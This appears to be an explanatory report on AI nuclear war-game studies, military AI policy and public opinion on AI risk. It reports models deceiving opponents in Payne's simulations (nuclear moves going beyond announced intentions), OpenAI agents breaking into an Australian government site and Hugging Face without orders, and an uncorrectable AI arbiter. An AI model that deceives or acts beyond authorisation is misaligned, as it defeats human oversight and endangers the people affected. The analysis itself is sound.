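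Those models are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer ones in a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

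On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Its 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time. Territory generally went to the side that escalated more, and a lead of five points won the game.

The models lied when it was to their advantage. Claude's moves usually matched what it had announced while the stakes were low, but most of its nuclear moves went further than it had announced. No model ever chose any of the eight options that made concessions. The mildest move any of them made was to return their forces to their starting positions, which happened in about 7% of moves. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

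GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

### Where does "98 percent" come from?

According to Calf Kicker, Rogan said in the Lazar episode that AI opts for nuclear responses around 98% of the time in simulated war games. The figure probably comes from Payne's study, which was published six weeks earlier, on 17 February 2026. The study had been widely reported, and the number in most of the headlines was 95%. But Calf Kicker paraphrases Rogan and names no study, so the connection is a guess.

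Payne gives the figure of 95% both for games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal and for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) includes both figures, the first in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* explains the second as 20 out of 21 games.

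| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which both sides made a nuclear signal or went further | 95% |
| Games with at least one move at the tactical nuclear level or above | 95% |
| Games that reached threats of all-out nuclear attack | 76% |
| Games with an all-out nuclear attack | 3 of 21, two of them by accident |
| Share of all moves at the tactical nuclear level or above | roughly 4% to 11% |

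The range in the last row combines two sources. Payne lists 28 such moves that had a following turn, out of about 650 moves, so the minimum is 4%. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, takes its figure of 11% for the most aggressive model from one of Payne's charts, so the average for all three models is at most 11%.

Nuclear strikes can make up a small share of moves and still occur in most games. An average game had about 31 moves. If each had an independent 7% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 90% of games would include at least one. Rogan's number is therefore close to the share of games with nuclear use, but "of the time" is badly wrong, because the models chose something else in at least about nine out of ten moves.

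Even 20 games out of 21 may be slightly too high a count, because some games may have counted as nuclear use without an explosion. Payne's count for the tactical level includes every option above it on his scale, and two of those are only threats. He notes that a side made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a lower figure of about 75% for tactical use and about half for threats of all-out attack. These may be averages across the three models, which come to 76% and 43% in Payne's figures. A model could play in a game that included a nuclear strike without launching one itself, so the rate per model is lower than the rate per game.

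### Are the models warlike, or are the games?

According to Calf Kicker, Rogan explained the result by saying that the machine's goal is to win and that maximum force may be the fastest way to do it. This fairly describes Payne's game. Conceding ground meant losing, because territory went to the side that escalated more. In one scenario, the models were told that hesitation meant total annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were reminded of the nuclear taboo, but also told that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation.

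The game also included accidents. Each time a side chose a nuclear-level move, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a move up to three steps more severe. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks, after the model had chosen a final warning in one case and several battlefield strikes in the other. Only Gemini ordered all-out nuclear war on purpose, and it did so once. Payne nevertheless writes of GPT's willingness to go that far, and the LessWrong post is right to object. But Payne does disclose the accidents, and choosing several battlefield strikes doesn't show much restraint.

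In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, report a very different result from Payne's. They let AI players set their own aims and write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The two countries avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then ordered that country to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times, and they say they don't know whether their first games were more peaceful than Payne's because the players had no assigned goals or because they could write their own moves.

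Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that it contains far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. No two countries have fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so models have only theory and exercises to learn from. League and Dawson saw an extreme case of learned habit in their games about Napoleon, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before.

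Payne's models behaved differently under the same rules, so the game can't be the whole explanation. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

Small changes in the question can also change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fictional conflict. Their side had nuclear weapons, the enemy had none, and launching would win the game with no risk of retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. The same models might therefore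 give different advice about a real war.

In the largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models gave about 380,000 answers to 151 situations written by experts, with different countries making the decision. The models were not competing for a score. In the 76 situations about a crisis or conflict, they could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, they chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats, and the highest rate of nuclear use was 1.9%.

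The experiments suggest that current models will readily threaten to use nuclear weapons, and that many will use them if the rules reward winning but not peace. They don't support the idea that a model left to itself nearly always uses nuclear weapons.

### How do people play?

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared humans and models directly. They had 214 national security experts play in teams through a crisis between the United States and China, and had older OpenAI models simulate such teams. The human and simulated teams shared much of their overall approach, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted more to changes in the scenario. The options did not include nuclear weapons.

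Joshua Keating, a Vox correspondent who spent months reporting on AI and nuclear weapons, also says models are quicker than human players to recommend sending nuclear signals or using nuclear weapons (Anderson, Keating and Patja, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, 2026). He suggests that a person may think of their own family burning, while a model draws on books about strategy.

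Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, which is a better record than the models'. But that record covers only a few serious crises, and Payne points out that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may have survived because nobody tested it hard enough. Ordinary people are more willing to use them than the record suggests. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

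### From a leader to an arbiter

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Rogan's hope goes further than that, and could mean either that every country has its own AI leader or that one AI system stands above them all.

The war games are fairly good evidence against the first arrangement. Rival AI leaders would still have secrets and reasons to break promises, and in Payne's games the AIs deceived each other without anyone telling them to. AI leaders might also react to each other too fast for people to step in. Keating compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another cut the Dow Jones share index by 9% within minutes.

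The games are much weaker evidence of how an AI arbiter would behave, because none of these experiments put a model in authority over both sides. An arbiter's makers would also tell it to prevent war rather than win one, and the same model might then behave very differently, as it did when League and Dawson changed the players' goals.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the situations about escalation all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. This inconsistency bears on whether countries could trust an AI judge, because a court that ruled differently on the same case from one day to the next would not settle many disputes. Taking the majority of many answers would make rulings more consistent, but the answers might all share a bias.

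There are signs of such bias. Jensen and colleagues report that in an earlier test based on United Nations Security Council records, models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. In their own study, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be a realistic judgement of how weak North Korea's other forces are, or it might be prejudice learned from the news. Models also give answers friendlier to a government when asked in the language of a country where that government controls the press, so an AI arbiter might give each side a different answer.

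The closest thing to a test of an AI mediator involved political disagreements among British people rather than war. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a model to write statements that groups with opposing views could all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This is encouraging for an arbiter's task of finding acceptable terms. But unlike governments in a military dispute, the participants had no forces to conceal and nothing to gain by lying.

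### Who could stop the peacekeeper?

An arbiter that could stop any country from attacking could also make any country obey. If it pursued a goal its makers had not intended, no army could correct it. People living under a bad national government can sometimes flee abroad or get help from another country, but neither would be possible under the arbiter. Most wars since 1945 have been fought inside countries, so to end war the arbiter would also have to decide when rebels and governments may use force. That is a broader job than the robots have in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*.

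Fearon's account strengthens the objection. Countries would give up their weapons in return for a promise of fair treatment, and once they had disarmed, nothing would force the arbiter to keep it. They would be in B's position, facing a rival about to become much stronger, and B's best choice was to fight early. A government that saw another country building such a system might therefore attack to stop it from being finished.

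Supporters can reply that a world without an arbiter also risks something nobody can undo. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%. Someone who believed that might accept a 10% risk of a permanent tyrant. But if the yearly chance is 0.1%, the risk over a century is only about 10%, and accepting a similar risk of permanent tyranny looks unwise, because survivors could rebuild after most nuclear wars. The reply depends on a guess, because nobody knows which yearly figure is closer to the truth.

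A better reply is to give the machine much less power. The LessWrong post suggests that nuclear treaties might one day include AI systems that can veto an escalation but never begin one. Each country would keep its own forces but could launch only if both its leaders and the system approved. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was false, and it was later found that sunlight on clouds had caused it. Suppose officers would wrongly approve a launch in one false alarm out of 100, and a fairly poor AI system would do so in one out of 10. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve a launch in only one false alarm out of 1,000. Much of that benefit would disappear if the officers got their information from the same system.

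The veto would weaken deterrence a little, because the system might wrongly block a genuine retaliation. Even if it did so one time in ten, an attacker would face a 90% chance of retaliation, which should be enough to deter nearly anyone. The system would not prevent conventional wars, and a government set on a nuclear attack could disconnect it first. But if other countries could see that happen, they would get a warning that they don't have today.

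## What rules on AI are meant to prevent war, and does the public want them?

Governments have been trying to keep people in charge of decisions about war, though Joe Rogan hopes that AI will take those decisions over. American presidents have twice agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, that people should stay in control, and the two countries are setting up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of these promises is legally binding, and talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons will go on until 2028. Most Americans put safety ahead of winning a race in AI, yet most also want their country to develop it faster than China does.

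### Five ways AI could start or widen a war

AI shortens the time people have to stop a mistake. If one side's software can find and strike targets within minutes, the other side must respond as fast or risk losing its forces, so both have a reason to take slower human officers out of the decision. A border clash that once took days to escalate, leaving time for governments to talk, could become a war within hours.

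Errors in warning systems could also start a war. On 9 November 1979, American officers saw what looked like a huge Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. They checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. An AI system might make fewer such mistakes, but most of its alarms would still be false because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the system catches every attack but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. False alarms would be ten times as common as true ones, so an alarm would have only a 9% chance of being true. An officer who had seen the system make no mistakes for 20 years might think an alarm was far more likely to be true than that.

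Autonomous weapons select and attack targets based on sensor readings instead of a person's decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Such a weapon could fire on a ship that no commander meant to attack. The public television programme *AI Goes to War* (GZERO World, 2026) describes a US Navy project called Whiplash for jet skis that carry explosives and steer themselves. They need no radio link, so an enemy can't stop them by jamming one, but the navy may not be able to call them back either.

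AI agents can break into foreign systems without anyone ordering it, as OpenAI's agents did with an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that China or the United States could convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A denial alone would prove little, because a government that had ordered an attack would also deny it.

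Finally, a country that expects a rival's AI to become unbeatable may attack before its own position gets worse, like the declining power in James Fearon's account of war. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Trump, who calls AI super intelligence or SI, said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A rival government that believed him would have a similar reason to act early.

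### What American forces used in Iran and Venezuela

The American military already uses AI to find targets. GZERO World's host, Ian Bremmer, said the Pentagon was reportedly using it to come up with hundreds of possible strikes in Iran, rank them and assess whether they would be legal. He also mentioned evidence that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but didn't say what they used it for. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, refers to reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology in Iran and Venezuela. Both were repeating earlier reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

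Bremmer's guest, the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, described the main system. Project Maven began in 2017, when analysts had time to look at only about 4% of the military's drone footage and the Pentagon wanted software to look at the rest. The Maven Smart System now combines more than 179 streams of data and uses image-recognition software to pick out objects. Language models, including Claude, help find possible targets and work out where they are, but commanders still approve the strikes.

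The army's 18th Airborne Corps showed Manson how AI had changed its decision cycle. People used to take part at six points. AI has replaced them at three, and at a fourth they only supervise, though they can step in.

The remaining people may not notice the software's mistakes. When the United States first used it to help Ukraine in 2022, it could not recognise tanks in snow because it had learned from desert images. It improved quickly after engineers retrained it on new satellite pictures, but somebody had to notice the fault first. Manson said the military knows its operators may trust AI too much but doesn't yet have a sufficient remedy.

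Supporters of these systems told Manson that people make mistakes in war all the time and a machine can't be worse. She replied that nobody knows yet. Some supporters who had returned from the front in Ukraine admitted to her that "AI atrocities are possible".

### Human control of nuclear weapons and major attacks

| Danger | Main response | What it commits governments to |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions too fast for people | Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, with no published method of checking |
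| False nuclear warnings | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as a political promise |
| Autonomous weapons | Talks in Geneva under a UN-backed convention | Two more years of work on an agreement |
| Cyberattacks nobody ordered | US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Setting up the channel, as a political promise |
| Fear of a rival's lead | US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchanging views |

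Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two governments had said this together. They probably gave up little by doing so, since neither is known to have wanted a computer to make that decision.

The statement covers the decision but not the information a president bases it on. If AI misreads a satellite image and a president has ten minutes to respond, a person will still make the decision, but will base it on the AI's error. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge, which also covered human involvement in the actions critical to informing such a decision. Neither the pledge nor the statement provides for inspections, and software is much harder to inspect than a missile silo, which satellites can photograph.

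Trump and Xi extended the principle to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main account comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These standards differ, because a drone that chose to destroy a single truck would break the first but perhaps not the second.

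China's account was vaguer. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That phrase could refer to weapons, chatbots or both. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

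The United States has not written the principle into law either. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November, Frudd reports. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The plan is compatible with the understanding with Xi, because officers can approve the attacks of a very large drone force, but it makes the missing definition of "involved" more important.

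### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. But countries at a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November decided only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

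Any member can block a decision, because the convention works by consensus. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of resisting stronger wording. Most countries want to go further. In October, 163 backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, as the Red Cross noted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Fewer have committed themselves to a binding result. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

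The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react might remain legal. The American government has long replied that the laws of war already cover such weapons and that better targeting can spare civilians. That may be true of a weapon that works as planned, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a weapon attacks something nobody chose.

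In 1995, members of the same convention agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. Members could not agree to ban landmines, so supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty in 1997. More than 160 countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave. Armies could give up blinding lasers easily because they hardly depended on them. Autonomous drones look more like landmines, because generals expect to need them.

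A majority of countries could take the subject to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. This might lead to a strong treaty that the main producers don't join. Such a treaty could still make such weapons less acceptable and harder to buy, but it would do little to prevent a clash between American and Chinese drones near Taiwan.

### A telephone line for AI incidents

Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. In November, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Bessent said the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He expected the dialogue to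 cover ways to test advanced models before release.

A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow, installed after the Cuban missile crisis, to explain that American aircraft were flying to the ship and not joining the war. Soviet ships nearby could see where the planes went. China couldn't watch AI agents this way, so it would need other evidence, such as the company's logs, and might suspect that someone had altered them.

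A government also can't warn anyone about an attack it doesn't know of. OpenAI took about ten days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. After a similar attack on a Chinese power company, Beijing might have to decide how to respond before anyone in Washington knew what had happened. The channel would work much better if American law required companies to report such incidents to the government within hours.

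Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Officials might also not answer a call. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but hardly used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the Pentagon announced no specific agreements.

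Of these arrangements, only the dialogue might reduce the fear of a rival's lead, and other American policies may be increasing that fear. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

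### A race to win or a shared danger?

Bessent treated AI as a race when he defended the American lead. He said AI-based cyberattacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A good argument for this view is that a promise to slow down restrains only those who keep it, and a country that falls behind may be unable to protect its banks, power stations or army. A lead can also leave time for caution, since a country two years ahead could spend a year on safety tests and still be first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to hold talks, though he considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

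People who describe AI as a shared danger doubt that any country can win a race to build it. Roman Yampolskiy told Rogan that it wouldn't matter which country built a system that nobody could control. Racing would leave less time to learn how to control such a system. An unauthorised attack by an AI agent could also draw both countries into a war that neither wanted.

A game shows how the two views differ. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

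If there is also a probability *p* that racing by either country causes a disaster worth −10 to both, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*. This is less than 3 once *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. A government that put the danger at 10% would therefore hold back if it were sure its rival would too. If the rival raced anyway, joining in would be worth 1 − 11*p*, slightly more than the −10*p* from holding back, because the danger exists either way.

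So even governments that fear a disaster may keep racing if they can't check on each other. Some limits would probably be easier to check than others. The largest AI models need data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. But an army could remove the human approval step from a drone with a software update, and satellites wouldn't detect the change.

### Do Americans want safety or a lead?

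In Quinnipiac's March poll, a slight majority of Americans opposed the US military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it, Birnbaum reports. The war with Iran was then about three weeks old. Some opponents might accept a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve, which is how the Pentagon describes its practice.

Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) also reports a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which nearly nine in ten Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. Only 37% thought AI would help national security. The Project promotes American competitiveness in technology, and "attack" could include a hacked email account, so these answers are weak evidence that people expect a war. They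 also fit both frames, because someone who expects an attack may want stronger defences, an agreement or both.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite, according to The Straits Times. But few people would oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly", and the question mentioned no drawbacks to doing so. In the same poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing, so at least 18% of respondents put safety first without calling a slowdown a good thing.

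CBS News reports that most people in a CBS/YouGov poll taken the same week wanted to slow AI down, but most also said the United States must develop it faster than China. If both polls represent the same public, at least 23% of Americans put safety ahead of leading in AI and still want to beat China (73% + 50% − 100%).

These wishes are compatible if both countries slow down. If each halves its speed, for example, the one in front stays in front. Trump has similarly promised to win the race while agreeing on guardrails with Xi. The wishes conflict only if the United States slows down alone, and many respondents may not have had that case in mind.

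Some respondents may have agreed with two things just because both sound good. A survey experiment could test this by telling half of the respondents that China had accepted the same limits and the other half that it had refused. If support for a slowdown were much higher in the first group, that would suggest that people want a joint slowdown, but it would not show how many would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres as part of the deal.

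## Do warnings, films and podcasts change what people believe?

Reading a warning about AI can make people more worried, at least for a few minutes. In experiments, headlines about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reliably lowering concern about present harms. Researchers know much less about the effects of films and podcasts, and nobody seems to have measured how Joe Rogan affects his listeners' views of AI. Real events such as the Hugging Face break-in are probably more persuasive than predictions to people who hear about them.

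### Why a worried audience doesn't prove influence

People who already fear AI have more reason to choose a programme about its dangers. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people worry about AI, and a podcast about it has no effect on anyone. If half of the worried people and a quarter of the others listen, the podcast has 200 worried listeners and 150 unworried ones. About 57% of its listeners would be worried, compared with 31% of everyone else. A pollster would find a gap of 26 points and could easily credit it to the podcast.

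Questioning the same people more than once helps a little in working out whether media use changes beliefs. Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that following technology news predicted later support for AI, while watching science fiction did so only under some conditions. Because the news habit came first, support for AI can't have caused it. But a liking for new gadgets might lead people both to read technology news and to grow fonder of AI, even if the news itself had no effect.

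Media habits may also matter less for AI than for older disputes. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans' politics and media habits predicted their views of climate science much better than their views of AI. Politicians and broadcasters have argued about climate change for decades, so people have had time to learn which opinion their side holds. The same may now be happening with AI, since Democrats and Republicans differed clearly on its dangers by October 2026.

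In a survey experiment, researchers decide at random who sees a warning, which avoids the problem of people choosing for themselves. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, and only about 31 of them (12.4%) used a survey experiment.

### What a few minutes of reading can do

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of single sentences about AI on 1,936 American adults from a probability panel in March 2020. One group read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither. All four groups then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI.

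On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. The control group averaged 2.50, and its difference from either of the other groups could be due to chance. If one person who read the hopeful sentence and one who read the frightening sentence were picked at random, the first would be more favourable about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

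One sentence is not much exposure, and few of these people had used anything like ChatGPT. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and questioned them before and after. Afterwards, the readers saw AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe.

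Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the reading had an effect than if it had none. For AI's effect on society it was about 147,000, so the change was almost certainly not due to chance, though a large Bayes factor does not mean a large change. On whether AI will replace human workers, the results were about seven times more probable if the reading had no effect, so the articles did not make people gloomier about everything. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive, possibly because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading.

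These 97 people had no control group of their own, and some may have guessed what answers the researchers expected. In the main experiment, which was stronger, another 718 people read neutral texts about AI systems, some of which described the systems in human terms, for example as making decisions or thinking. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. People seem to respond more to what a text claims than to whether it makes a machine sound human.

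Very short messages can change opinions on narrower subjects. In December 2022, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues showed about 800 Americans one of four real tweets about AI image generators, and about 200 others none (*Artists or art thieves?*, 2024). In one tweet, the founder of an AI company defended AI images as "real art". In another, an artist said he was extremely concerned. The tweets influenced what people thought about AI art and its threat to artists. Image generators were new to most people then, and opinions on a new subject are usually easier to change.

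None of these researchers checked whether the effects lasted, and research on political advertising gives reason to doubt that they did. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised where and when a Texas governor's television advertisements ran, and found a strong effect on voters that mostly disappeared within about a week. The effects of AI warnings might last longer, because people know less about AI and have fewer old opinions to return to, but researchers would have to question the same people again a month later to find out.

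### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed his argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

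Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
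|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as expected if the talk gave them arguments they had not heard. The result for experts depends on two people. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, a smaller change than it sounds because 70% is the next range up.

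Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the talk's effect from that of everything else about the evening. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and those who disliked the event may have been more likely to leave or skip a survey. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll.

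The survey is therefore decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of interested people who are new to the subject. It doesn't show how the same hour would affect people who would never have come.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics, including *Nature*'s editors in June 2023, think warnings about AI change what people believe. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. If the editors are right about the public, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

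In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to match *The New York Times*.

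The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from those of the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
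| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

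The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from these harms came in May, when those who had read about extinction rated the harms' impact 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The unadjusted P-value for June was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. That rules out a large fall, but not one of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

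In every group, people also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones. A few headlines did not change that order.

Some readers draw stronger conclusions from the study than its authors do. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes says more cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

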